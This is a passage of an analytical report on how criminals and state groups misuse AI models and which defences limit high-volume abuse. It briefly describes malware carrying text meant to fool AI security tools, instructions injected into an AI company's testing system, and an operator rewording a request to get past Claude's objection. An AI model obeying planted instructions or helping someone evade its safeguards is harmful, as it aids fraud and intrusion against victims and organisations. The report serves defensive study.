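| Program | AI feature | Seen in real operations? |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Asks a model for commands that collect documents and system information | Yes |
| QUIETVAULT | Uses AI tools on the victim's computer to look for more passwords and keys | Yes |
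| FRUITSHELL | Contains text meant to get past AI security software | Yes |
| PROMPTFLUX | Asks Google's Gemini to rewrite the program's own code | No, experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Has a model write ransomware scripts while the program runs | No, proof of concept |

Querying a language model during an attack is a new technique, but these programs used it for tasks that malware could already do. The Russian state-backed group APT28 used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program requested commands from a model to collect information about the computer and copy documents into a folder. A programmer could have written those commands in advance. Having a model write them may make the program harder to recognize, but the victim loses the same documents. Another of these programs, PROMPTFLUX, couldn't yet break into anything, and its author had disabled the feature that rewrote its code.

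In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group again reported "productivity gains". It had not seen state-backed hackers or influence operators achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". It had found another program, HONESTCUE, that used Gemini to generate some of its code while running, but suspected that one person or a small group was still testing the idea.

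Google claimed in November that attackers were doing something new, and in February that nothing new had made a fundamental difference. Both claims can be true of the same malware, and attackers hadn't gone backwards over the winter.

By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing an "industrial-scale application of generative models" by attackers. It reported the AI-assisted zero-day exploit and a malicious Android program called PROMPTSPY, which sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and gets back instructions on where to tap or swipe. One of the less original examples was a program aimed at Ukrainian organizations. It contained harmless code, probably written by a model and meant to hide the program's purpose, that checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. Google added that attackers mostly use models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting.

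Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that none of its cyber cases depended on an "entirely novel technique that defenders have never seen", but also that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". These claims can both be true if AI has enabled people to use old techniques that they couldn't use before.

Even the previously unknown WordPress flaw that the French-speaking hacktivist exploited needn't contradict Anthropic's first claim. The flaw was a race condition, a familiar kind of mistake in which the result depends on which of two actions happens first. Exploiting a new instance of a familiar mistake isn't a new kind of attack, although website owners are no better prepared for it.

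### New techniques, new attackers or new scale

If a novel attack means a new technique, the claim is nearly right. The main exceptions are malware that queries a model and attacks on AI systems, such as the malicious instructions that GTG-50020 fed to an AI company's testing system. The second kind depends more on the victim's use of AI than on the attacker's, because companies that connect language models to their secret keys have created a new target that attackers could exploit even without a model of their own.

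The claim is weaker if "novel" includes attacks by people who couldn't have carried them out before. A beginner who uses AI to carry out a known attack hasn't created a new kind of attack, but AI has increased the number of attackers, not just the productivity of existing ones.

The best published example of a beginner who became capable is the person who broke into more than 600 firewalls, whose notes recorded repeated failures against better defenses. Other cases are less clear. One of the two undergraduates in GTG-10007 had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The ShinyHunters affiliates may not have been beginners either. Anthropic doesn't show what any of these people could do without Claude, so it is hard to tell whether they gained new abilities or only saved time.

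Evidence of greater scale can't refute the claim, since a productivity gain lets attackers do more of the same thing. Suppose 100 gangs each break into five companies a year, and AI raises that to 15. Suppose it also brings in 20 new gangs that each break into five. Break-ins rise from 500 to 1,600, and 1,000 of the extra 1,100 come from gangs that already existed. An investigator could truthfully report no new techniques and few new attackers in a year when break-ins more than tripled.

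### What would prove the claim wrong?

A source is good evidence for the claim only if it would have looked different had the claim been false. The table lists signs that should have appeared in each source if new techniques were common or if AI had brought in many new attackers.

| Source | Sign of new techniques | Sign of many new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's account records | Requests that fit no known kind of attack | Beginners coming away with complete, working tools |
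| Google's malware samples and break-in investigations | Damage done by methods that investigators couldn't match to earlier cases | Many unknown and otherwise clumsy groups succeeding at difficult attacks |
| Anthropic's chosen cases | At least one attack that depended on an unfamiliar method | People succeeding at attacks they had failed at without AI |
| Criminal forums | People selling or teaching the new methods | Beginners showing off successes, and falling prices for hacking services |

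OpenAI's records are a weak test of whether attackers have developed new techniques. When its models refused to write malware outright, the Russian-speaking developer asked for separate pieces of code that looked harmless and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI might have seen much the same pieces even if the finished program had been completely new. It says it can't verify what happened outside its platform.

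Anthropic's cases are a better test because it chose the "most notable and novel" activity it had found. If even those cases include no completely unfamiliar technique, such techniques are probably rare among the attacks Anthropic can detect. Its systems could still miss some, since attacks that nobody has seen before are the hardest to recognize.

The same selection makes the cases a poor guide to how common AI-run attacks are. In most of the cyber operations Anthropic describes, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack itself. But only 6.5% of the 832 banned accounts used AI to move through a victim's network. These measures differ and cover periods that only partly overlap, but anyone who read only the case studies would probably overestimate how much of the misuse looks like them.

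### What a developer can't see

Developers can read conversations only with their own models. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had seen an underground tool advertised as offering autonomous agents, but no evidence of such capabilities in real attacks. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described one such attack, the GTG-1002 spying campaign. Google could be right about what it had seen and still give readers a false impression of what attackers were doing.

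Attackers also move between models. The Chinese-speaking hackers who wrote phishing emails with ChatGPT asked it how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model. OpenAI thinks they were exploring mass phishing, using software to collect addresses and write something to interest each person. OpenAI could see them polishing individual emails, but couldn't tell whether they ever sent personalized emails in bulk, which would increase volume far more.

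Developers cannot see how people use open-weight models on their own computers. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied "uncensored" models, which people have altered so they will produce harmful material. The researchers found criminals on underground forums sharing scripts for building cheap alternatives to paid criminal chatbots.

Investigators can sometimes detect the use of an open-weight model anyway. The malware PROMPTSTEAL used Qwen, and Google could tell because the code contained the instructions it sent to the model. A scam email contains no such instructions. Developers and security companies are therefore more likely to miss local models in scams and propaganda than in malware of this kind. A mediocre model may also be good enough for scams and propaganda.

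Anthropic also can't see what happens to influence operations once they go live. Google Threat Intelligence Group similarly saw propagandists use Gemini to draft articles and other material but couldn't find the results online. The propagandists may not have published the material, or they may have published it where Google didn't look or in a form Google didn't recognize. Google reports no AI breakthrough in influence operations, but it couldn't check what effect, if any, this material had.

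Commercial interests make the reports even harder to judge, because developers have reasons both to reassure and to alarm. OpenAI published its finding of no novel capabilities alongside assurances that its models refuse clearly malicious requests and help people spot scams. Google followed its warning about industrial-scale misuse by mentioning Big Sleep and CodeMender, its own AI tools for finding and fixing software flaws. Readers often give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest, but it is hard to tell which statements in these reports do. Anthropic's claim that Claude lets one person do a team's work reflects badly on its safety record but also makes the product look capable.

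### What offenders tell one another

Criminals' own conversations avoid many of these problems. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched for AI-related words in the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and December 2025, but many weren't about AI, because the search words included "model" and "prompt". They analyzed about 3,200 threads closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

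Most forum members who got useful code from AI could already program. They used it to fix errors and look up commands, much as they had used search engines and reference sheets. Beginners gained little, partly because they could already get ready-made attack scripts from other criminals. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software flaw.

They also found little sign that anyone had succeeded with "dark AI", chatbots sold specifically for crime. Most of the discussion was speculation and requests for free access. People who claimed to have built one well-known product wrote that it was just an unrestricted chatbot, and that anyone could do as well or better with ChatGPT.

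AI had made more of a difference in businesses that earn very little per attempt, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. Even there, people spent hours editing the text and making automated accounts look human. This finding is also a check on the method, because if forum members kept quiet about everything that worked, the researchers shouldn't have found these uses.

Hughes and colleagues argue that major changes in hacking would also have left traces. When a criminal method works, other people usually start selling tools, lessons and technical support for it. The researchers found almost no such trade in AI agents for running criminal infrastructure, such as servers or networks of infected computers.

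But a lack of discussion doesn't always mean a lack of use. Threads about automatic article writing peaked early and then declined, which the researchers think may be because the method had started to work well and people had fewer questions. Skilled attackers may also have reasons not to share a profitable trick. The study covers only forums that are open to anyone, so it doesn't show what happens in private groups.

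Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, analyzed more than 160 forum conversations and found some signs of a trade in AI support services. According to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, some posts advertised hourly help with setting up models and connecting them to existing criminal tools. Several elite forums had opened dedicated AI sections. Other posts described AI assistants for scam call centres that suggest replies to the human caller and pass victims to live agents.

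The studies agree more about who benefits. In the conversations Dupont and colleagues studied, people stressed that turning a model's code into working malware still takes expertise. Dupont expects scammers to benefit from AI sooner and more systematically than malware writers.

Scepticism on the forums goes back at least to 2023. Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* revisited some forums a year after the company's first study of November 2023 and found only a slight shift. A larger shift came in early 2026. When Hughes and colleagues extended their study to July of that year, they found that forum members had begun using Claude for programming on a large scale, though mostly for ordinary coding tasks. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and others finished a project with AI but couldn't make money from it.

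Some members also reported falling prices for software work. This could be because AI has let more people compete for the work, or because some customers now write their own software.

The 2026 update is less reliable than the original study because an AI classifier selected at least 548 of the 575 threads that the researchers read for it. In the original study, they had warned that the classifier's selections would be "wholly misleading" on their own, because it favoured long discussions about programming with AI. Claude's popularity probably did rise, since a simple count of threads that mention Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026. The conclusions about who benefited are less certain.

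Hughes and colleagues found no evidence that, up to mid-2026, AI had caused major structural disruption on the hacking side of cybercrime. Anthropic's cases cover mostly the same months, so timing can't explain the difference. But a few dozen capable operators could break into many organizations without changing what thousands of people on open forums do. Hughes and colleagues also set out to study the low-level underground, not states or serious organized crime.

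### Much talk of hacking, little of cashing out

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) counted mentions of AI at different stages of fraud in nine communities on Dread, a forum reachable only through the anonymity network Tor. Of 373,024 posts and comments up to January 2026, 1,102 (0.3%) contained at least one of the study's AI search terms. The monthly rate was about 20 times higher after ChatGPT's release than before.

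The hacking community produced 18% of the content but 62% of the AI mentions. The two communities devoted to defrauding banks and laundering money had only eight mentions between them. At the forum's average rate, they would have had about 52, so their small size doesn't explain the gap.

The researchers write that AI "saturates" the communities where people share knowledge, which seems too strong when the terms appear in only 1% of hacking posts and comments. They may have undercounted, because their list doesn't include plain "AI" and a fraudster who translates messages with ChatGPT has no particular reason to mention it. Still, if AI had transformed the way criminals turn stolen data into money, there would probably be more than eight mentions where they discuss that work. Gangs in the scam compounds also kept people in charge of taking the largest payments.

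The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that criminals and state-linked attackers are actively using AI, and that its use for manipulation is documented "but not yet widespread". The report reviews existing research, so its agreement with other sources isn't independent confirmation. It also warns that there is little systematic data on how common or severe AI-assisted scams and similar crimes are. Without such data, reviewers can't tell whether AI plays a part in 5% of scams or 50%, and a list of documented cases could look much the same either way.

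## If models became cheaper but no better, what would limit the harm?

If AI models never became more capable than they are in late 2026 but kept getting cheaper, attackers could run more copies, and harm would probably keep rising for a while. How far it rose would depend mostly on the parts of a crime that models don't do, such as moving stolen money.

Today's models are already good enough for the scams, influence operations and break-ins described so far. The cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found only one case of misuse involving its more capable Fable and Mythos models, in which somebody used a model's answers to train another model. Criminals could still gain from better models. Anthropic puts stronger safeguards on its top models, which may have kept criminals away, and the group that attacked thirty AI companies was trying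 to reach an unreleased model.

### The work that stays expensive

If AI takes over a share *s* of an operation's cost and does that part *f* times more cheaply, the total cost falls by a factor of

1 ÷ [(1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *f*]

Say a gang spends $100 on each victim, $80 of it on conversation and $20 on taking and moving the money. If models do the talking for a twentieth of the price, the gang spends $4 on conversation and $24 in total, a 4.2-fold reduction. Even if the talking were free, the gang would still spend the other $20, so the total could fall at most fivefold. Computer engineers use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it.

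| Share of cost AI takes over | 20 times cheaper | 200 times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 18.3 | 20 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 66.9 | 100 |

A gang that already uses AI for 80% of its work would cut its costs by a factor of 4.9 instead of 4.2 if the price of AI fell another tenfold. It would save far more by giving AI another 15% of the work at the old price. In the scam division in Myanmar where 87% of staff worked on conversation, free models that took over all of that work would cut labour costs by a factor of at most 7.7, assuming every worker costs the same.

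The formula also assumes that the price of the remaining work stays the same. If every gang starts looking at once for people to move money, those people can charge more. If the $20 doubled to $40, the gang's total cost would be $44, a reduction by a factor of only 2.3.

### Why most possible attacks don't happen

Most internet users suffer no serious harm in a given year, although many ignore security advice. Herley and his Microsoft colleague Dinei Florêncio tried to explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). A determined attacker with one target only has to find that person's weakest point, but someone who attacks millions of people has to pay to look for weak points across all of them, so the attack must make money on average.

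In their example, a bank customer uses a dog's name as a password. Knowing the name might let an attacker into an occasional account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

AI cuts this kind of cost. In the spear-phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues, researching one person and writing to them cost about $17 by hand and four cents with AI. At those prices, a million people would cost $17 million by hand or $40,000 with AI. If a dog's name got the attacker into one account in 10,000, that would be 100 accounts. Each would have to bring in $170,000 to cover the manual research, but only $400 to cover the automated research. Plenty of people have $400 in the bank, so the attack might now be profitable if the thief could get the money out.

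Choosing whom to attack raises the same screening problem as the "Nigerian" email. Herley describes an attacker who needs one success in 20 attempts when only one person in 10,000 is a profitable target. This attacker needs clues that are about 500 times more common among profitable targets than among everyone else. Doctors have spent decades improving mammograms, yet a positive result is only about 14.5 times more common in women with breast cancer than in women without it.

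If AI cuts the cost of an attempt by a factor of 4.2, one success in 83 attempts is enough, and the clues need to be only about 120 times more common, which is still eight times better than a mammogram. If the cost fell a hundredfold, the clues would need to be only five times more common, and attackers could probably find clues that good. But the table above shows that a hundredfold fall requires AI to take over work that makes up at least 99% of the cost. Cheap models could therefore open up a huge number of new targets, but only for attacks that need almost no human work.

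### A stolen password isn't money

*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from Regulation E, an American rule that limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the consumer reports it promptly. Most banks refund the whole amount.

They infer from this that a password alone can't be enough to empty an account. If it were, any customer could secretly send their own savings to another account they controlled, blame a thief and collect a refund. Banks would go broke. So banks must be able to reverse any payment that requires only a password.

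Thieves get around this by using money mules, who receive stolen money and pass it on in a form the bank can't reverse. Many mules believe they have a real job handling payments for a foreign company. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes $9,000 back from the mule, who ends up $8,100 poorer. If the mule doesn't have the money, the bank may never recover it. Either way, the thief needs a new mule after one or two transfers.

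Passwords seem to have been much easier to get than mules. Researchers who examined one botnet found 8,310 stolen banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. At one transfer per mule, the thieves would have needed about 300,000 mules a year to use them all. Florêncio and Herley also quote Cisco's estimate that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for each available mule.

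Phishers' choice of targets fits this account. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) reports that 40% of phishing sites in 2007 imitated PayPal, while the four largest American investment firms together attracted less than 1% of attacks. One of those firms, Fidelity, managed about 100 times as much money as PayPal handled in a year. But PayPal existed to let strangers pay each other, while Fidelity mostly held savings that customers rarely moved.

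Florêncio and Herley conclude that if thieves already have more passwords than they can use, a small fall in password theft won't reduce fraud. By the same logic, if cheap AI tripled the number of stolen passwords without adding any money mules, thieves could choose richer accounts but shouldn't be able to empty many more of them.

Some of the evidence for a mule shortage is weak. Florêncio and Herley rely partly on the low prices of stolen credentials, which sellers offered for 5% or less of the money in the account. But they also warn that sellers often cheat and that no published study had documented a completed sale. Prices could be low because buyers don't trust the sellers, in which case the low prices would be little evidence of a mule shortage.

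Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers online crime, objected to Florêncio and Herley's claim that mules are the real victims. He replied that the main victims are small and mid-sized businesses, which are liable for their own losses (jabenninghoff, *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, 2012). Florêncio and Herley acknowledge that Regulation E doesn't cover businesses. They list five thefts that Krebs had documented, in which banks blocked or recovered about $4 million of $5 million. Krebs's objection matters a great deal for who loses the money but less for the bottleneck, because a thief with a company's password still has to move the money somewhere.

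A bigger problem for their argument is that many victims now send the money themselves. Someone who buys cryptocurrency and transfers it to a fake investment site does the mule's job for the thief, since nobody can simply reverse the payment. Complaints mentioning cryptocurrency accounted for more than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. The thief still has to turn the cryptocurrency into spendable money, but a shortage of mules with ordinary bank accounts probably limits fraud less than it did in 2011.

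### Accounts, attention and buyers

Things other than money would also stay scarce. Hughes and colleagues use an older model of how criminal businesses grow. It distinguishes bottlenecks, which slow growth, from saturation, which sets a hard limit on it. Accounts and phone numbers are bottlenecks, because a criminal can usually pay for more.

A gang needs a working phone number to send scam texts. Suppose a number costs $1 and sends 500 texts before the phone company blocks it. The number then costs a fifth of a cent per text. At $1 per million tokens, writing a fresh 50-token text costs a two-hundredth of a cent, so the number costs 40 times as much per text as the writing. Making the model free would cut the combined cost by about 2%.

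Attention is closer to a hard limit. A person who receives ten times as many messages doesn't have ten times as long to read them, and can lose the same savings only once. Attention limits propaganda even more, as the French agency's thousands of unread articles suggest.

Criminals also reduce one another's profits. Florêncio and Herley describe password theft as a business that anyone can enter, so new thieves keep arriving until it pays no better than other work. Meanwhile, people become more suspicious and companies improve their filters. In an invented example, ten gangs share $10 million a year, so each makes $1 million. Cheap models then bring in 30 more gangs, and the extra attacks lead to defences that shrink the total to $8 million, so each gang makes $200,000. Victims lose less money overall, even though everyone receives far more scam messages.

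Criminals also need buyers for what they steal, and buyers may not pay much. Herley cites a market where criminals paid $100 to $180 per thousand infected computers in rich countries, or less than 20 cents each. A botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

Extortion avoids this problem because the thief sells the data back to its owner, who may pay to keep it private even if nobody else would buy it. The limits on extortion are how many companies will pay and how many negotiations a gang can run at once.

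### How the limits could give way

Even if models stopped improving, programmers could spend years connecting them to payment systems, customer databases and other software, which would raise the share of the work that AI does. Hughes and colleagues write that a major barrier to growth for many criminal businesses is automating "boring" work, such as administration, cashing out and dealing with customers. Ordinary companies want to automate most of the same work, and criminals often adopt tools that legitimate businesses have developed.

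Recruiting mules is also mostly conversation. The recruiter advertises a fake job, answers questions and persuades the applicant to act quickly, much as a scammer would. Florêncio and Herley thought managing mules might be harder than stealing passwords, partly because a thief has to judge how much to send before the bank gets suspicious or the mule runs off with the money. A model could handle the messages. The number of people with bank accounts would stay the same, but the gang could talk to far more of them, in countries where it had never been able to recruit.

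Working in new languages could give criminals new victims. Hughes and colleagues suggest that better translation could also widen the markets for criminal labour and customers, which depend heavily on shared language. People in a country that scammers used to ignore may be less suspicious, at least at first.

Small targets are another source of growth. Florêncio and Herley calculate that if thieves stole $10,000 each from 1% of the 1.25 million American businesses with 10 to 1,000 employees, they would make $125 million a year. If cheaper attacks raised the share to 10%, the total would be $1.25 billion. At one transfer per mule, though, the thieves would need 125,000 mules a year instead of 12,500. They could avoid needing mules by demanding ransoms in cryptocurrency, which businesses would send to them directly.

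Running more copies of a model would also remove the limit set by the number of human attackers, which Herley thought obvious. He points out that two billion internet users would outnumber even two million attackers by a thousand to one, so most users could never face a persistent attacker of their own. If each attacker ran a thousand agents, there would be one agent for every user. Running most of those agents would still lose money unless they could find people who were profitable to attack.

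Criminals already appear able to produce or buy some of the scarce inputs. GTG-50020, the group that attacked the AI companies, also had what Anthropic calls a "fraud account factory". Its software opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, got them through identity checks and stored them for later use. The group didn't need a person to set up each account, but it paid outside services for parts of the process.

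Accounts for using AI are also available in large numbers. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which was allegedly copying Claude's answers to train its own models. The traffic quickly moved to a second pool, and some of the accounts also carried requests from other companies. Alibaba can spend much more than a scam gang, and what is true of AI accounts may not apply to phone numbers or bank accounts. But the case shows that sellers can supply thousands of AI accounts to a buyer willing to pay.

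Some businesses don't need the scarce input. The dating-app studio didn't need money mules because its users paid through the apps. It did need app stores to list its apps, and it designed more than 20 of the apps to look unrelated so that reviewers wouldn't link them. A studio that gave up live video could also drop its gig workers, though its users might then trust it less.

### A low scenario and a high one

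Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures similar to the ones here. In "Vibercrime", criminals use AI piecemeal and their businesses stay much the same. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after an anime series, individuals can buy a largely automated criminal gang as a package. The researchers offer the second as a way to think about early trends, not as a prediction. Even in that future, they expect gangs to compete for servers, infected machines and ways to take payment.

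An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the bottlenecks. A group of gangs now approaches a million people a year. Each approach costs an average of $10, including all the later work, and 1% of people pay an average of $2,000. The gangs could also approach many less promising people, of whom 0.5% would pay an average of $1,000. They don't, because each of those approaches would cost $10 and bring in an average of only $5.

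In both scenarios, models get no better, but their part of the work costs a twentieth as much as it does now. The scenarios differ in how much of the work models take over and whether the gangs can find more people to move the money.

| | Now | Low scenario | High scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of present cost that AI takes over | – | 80% | 95% |
| Cost of an approach | $10 | $2.40 | $0.98 |
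| Victims whose money the gangs can move | 10,000 | 15,000 | No limit |
| People approached | 1 million | 2 million | 10.3 million |
| Victims | 10,000 | 15,000 | About 56,000 |
| Losses | $20 million | $25 million | $66 million |

In the low scenario, the less promising people are now worth approaching, since each approach costs $2.40 and brings in $5. But the gangs can handle only 5,000 more victims, so they stop after another million approaches. Losses rise by a quarter, while the number of people approached doubles. The gangs spend $4.8 million instead of $10 million, so most of the benefit of cheap AI goes to their profits.

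In the high scenario, the gangs keep spending $10 million and can move as much money as they take. Losses more than triple. They could rise further, because each extra approach costs about a dollar and still brings in $5, so the gangs have good reason to reinvest their profits. Eventually the gangs would run out of people worth spending a dollar to approach.

Neither scenario fits every crime. Password theft seems closer to the low scenario because it depends on money mules. Apps that collect small payments, and scams whose victims send cryptocurrency, could grow more. An increase in scam messages wouldn't show which scenario was closer to the truth, because messages increase in both.

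The best indicator to watch is the commission that mules charge for moving stolen money. In the low scenario, gangs can cheaply reach more victims than they can handle, so they should bid against one another for mules. Finding one more victim takes 200 approaches, costs $480 and brings in $1,000, so a gang would gain by paying up to $520 extra to have that victim's money moved. In the high scenario, the supply of mules or other ways to take payment grows with the number of victims, so the commission should stay flat or fall.

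Commissions could also rise because police arrest more mules or banks get better at spotting them. Investigators would therefore need to compare places with similar enforcement, or check whether commissions rise whenever models get cheaper. They could look for commission figures in seized chat logs, court records and advertisements on criminal forums. Payment records would be more reliable than advertisements, since anyone can post an offer that nobody accepts.

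## Which defences work against volume?

Mass abuse is profitable only while each attempt costs very little, so a defence can work without catching anybody if it makes the average attempt unprofitable. The best measured results come from defences that target payments. Complaints to card companies shut down much of the online trade in counterfeit software, and a British refund rule cut losses from one kind of scam by about a fifth. Attackers can usually replace a banned account or a blocked message much more easily than they can find a new bank.

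### Banning accounts

A ban forces an attacker to buy and set up a new account, but this adds little to the cost of each conversation if the old account was used heavily first. Suppose a replacement costs $30 in fees and labour. If a scammer's account holds 1,000 conversations before the developer catches it, replacing it adds three cents to the cost of each one. If it holds only ten, replacing it adds $3, more than the $2 a long chat cost in the earlier example. Catching accounts sooner can therefore raise a scammer's costs more than catching a larger share of them late.

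Operators plan campaigns and write material on Claude before they publish anything, so Anthropic can sometimes stop an influence operation before it has an audience. Anthropic also tries to link accounts and websites that belong to the same operation. The French agency's 70 or so news sites looked independent, but they shared hosting, which helped investigators trace them all to one Claude account. Linking accounts matters because one operator can have many. The Bangladeshi operator had 29, so banning one would have removed only about 3% of his capacity.

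Operators try to prevent this by hiding their location, using foreign phone numbers and switching between accounts. Stolen API keys are even harder to deal with, because the account belongs to an honest customer. According to Anthropic, thieves sell keys through brokers to unofficial resellers, who replace each key when it runs out. Cancelling a key may not help for long. In one scheme, malicious software stayed on victims' computers and collected their new login sessions after they had reset the old ones.

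Fraud by sellers makes illicit access to AI models less reliable for criminals, though it also supplies more stolen accounts. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly connected its customers to a different model and stole their login details.

Limits on bulk use are another option. The dating-app studio's 2.36 million messages in two weeks come to about 169,000 a day, so a daily cap of 1,000 per account would have forced it to run about 169 accounts. But a cap would also restrict honest businesses, such as a bank whose customer-service system might send just as many messages. Asking heavy users to prove who they are would do less damage to those businesses. The studio bought its access through resellers, though, so the resellers would have to do the checking.

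It is hard to say how much these defences reduce harm, because a ban does little if the operation is back at full output the next day. Traffic from the accounts that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba soon moved to other accounts, but a scam gang with less money might take weeks to recover, or give up.

### Why one request can look harmless

Most requests in a scam or propaganda campaign are for ordinary work, such as translating a message or drafting a job contract. When Claude objected to the political weighting in the Bangui radio station's criteria for scoring staff, the operator kept the weighting but gave it a neutral name. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them, the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

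Misuse is easier to recognise across many requests than in a single one. One flirtatious message from an invented character could come from a game, but thousands of such characters claiming to be human could hardly be innocent. To detect this pattern, a developer has to examine many conversations together, which intrudes more on users' privacy and produces false alarms.

Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 run scams. A detector that catches 90% of the scammers and wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000 would flag about 10,900 accounts, only 900 of which belong to scammers. The developer would have to either ban about 11 honest customers for every scammer or pay people to review the flagged accounts, in which case the number of reviewers would limit how many accounts the defence could handle.

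Even a correct refusal may remove only one source of help. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested the campaign had gone ahead without it. The wider effort seemed to involve at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own systems.

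### Models that no ban reaches

A developer can't take back an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. These models tend to trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. That delay gives defenders some time to prepare for attacks that need the newest abilities, but it offers little protection against volume misuse, which often doesn't need them. The phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues used two models from 2024, and open-weight models have since overtaken both.

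An open-weight model doesn't have to match the best closed model to be worth using. In the "Nigerian" email example, a model that persuaded half as many victims as a human scammer was still profitable. Bans therefore probably hinder difficult break-ins more than simple scams, because a somewhat worse model is a bigger handicap when an agent has to navigate an unfamiliar network.

Bans still have some value against simple scams, because running a model locally takes equipment and some technical knowledge, and a beginner may not bother. Closed models also produce the account records that much of the public evidence about misuse depends on.

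### Blocking messages on the way

Email filters worked well against the Storm botnet's spam, but a filter removes only a share of messages, so the number that gets through rises with the number sent. A filter that catches 99% of a million messages misses 10,000. If the spammer sends ten million, the filter has to catch 99.9% to keep the number missed at 10,000.

Phone numbers, domain names and established accounts cost more to replace than wording, so they are better targets for blocking. Blocking the 16 related domain names in Netcraft's data would stop all 585 phishing addresses that used them, however well a model had written the pages.

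On social media, removing one account that already has an audience may do more than deleting thousands of posts that nobody reads. In a campaign that OpenAI linked to the Russian network Rybar, some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the posting account mattered more than the use of AI. Checking advertisers should also limit reach, since the "Date Bait" scammers reached their targets through paid adverts.

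Platforms have to be careful about letting users trigger these removals. The Chinese operators also filed abusive complaints against dissidents' accounts. If a platform automatically suspended anyone who received 100 complaints, someone could silence a real person by using a model to write 100 different ones.

### Charging for each message

Charging senders for each email would make bulk sending less profitable. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed an alternative to charging money, in which the sender's computer would have to solve a moderately hard puzzle for each email. The puzzle would depend on the message, the time and the recipient, so a spammer couldn't solve one and reuse the answer for every recipient.

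The puzzle might take ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. Someone who sent five emails a day would hardly notice the delay. A spammer's computer could send at most 8,640 emails a day, so sending a million would take almost four months.

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated in two ways how hard the puzzle would have to be.

In the first, spammers buy their own computers. Each machine costs at most $1 a day to own and run, and the spammer wants another $1 a day for labour. Advertisers had once paid as much as a tenth of a cent per email, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return if sending became harder. 2,000 emails a day would then bring in the $2 needed. To limit each machine to that number, each puzzle must take 43 seconds (86,400 seconds a day ÷ 2,000).

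In the second case, spammers use a million hijacked computers and pay nothing for them. People were sending about 25 billion legitimate emails a day. Keeping spam to 1% of that would mean limiting the hijacked computers to 250 million emails a day, or 250 each. The puzzle a computer solves to send each email would then have to take 346 seconds.

| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack computers |
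|---|---|---|
| Most emails a spammer's machine may send per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Emails an average honest machine sends per day | 60 | 60 |
| Room for honest senders above the average | 8 times | 4 times |

The first column allows honest senders only eight times the average, instead of 33, because spammers would buy machines that solve puzzles up to four times faster.

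Many honest senders would need to send more than that. Laurie and Clayton looked at about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that 0.6% sent more than eight times the average in a day and 1.6% sent more than four times. The problem was worse over shorter periods, because a spammer's machine can solve puzzles all night, while many people switch on their computers just before sending several emails. Measured hourly, the puzzles would hinder between 5% and 13% of customers.

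That argument is strong against making everyone solve the same puzzle for every email, but weaker against Dwork and Naor's original proposal, which would have exempted people the recipient already knew and let approved bulk senders pay a fee instead. Adam Back, who had independently invented a similar system called hashcash, objected that the calculation left out schemes that require a puzzle only for a first contact. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that he and Clayton had wanted to test the pure version, and that such changes would bring many complications.

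Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* suggested giving puzzles only to senders of suspected spam. If a filter suspected 1% of honest messages, honest senders would do a hundredth of the work they would do if every message required a puzzle, but the scheme would depend on the filter. Hijacked computers are a problem for any version, and according to CircleID, Dwork herself agreed that they made the idea unusable.

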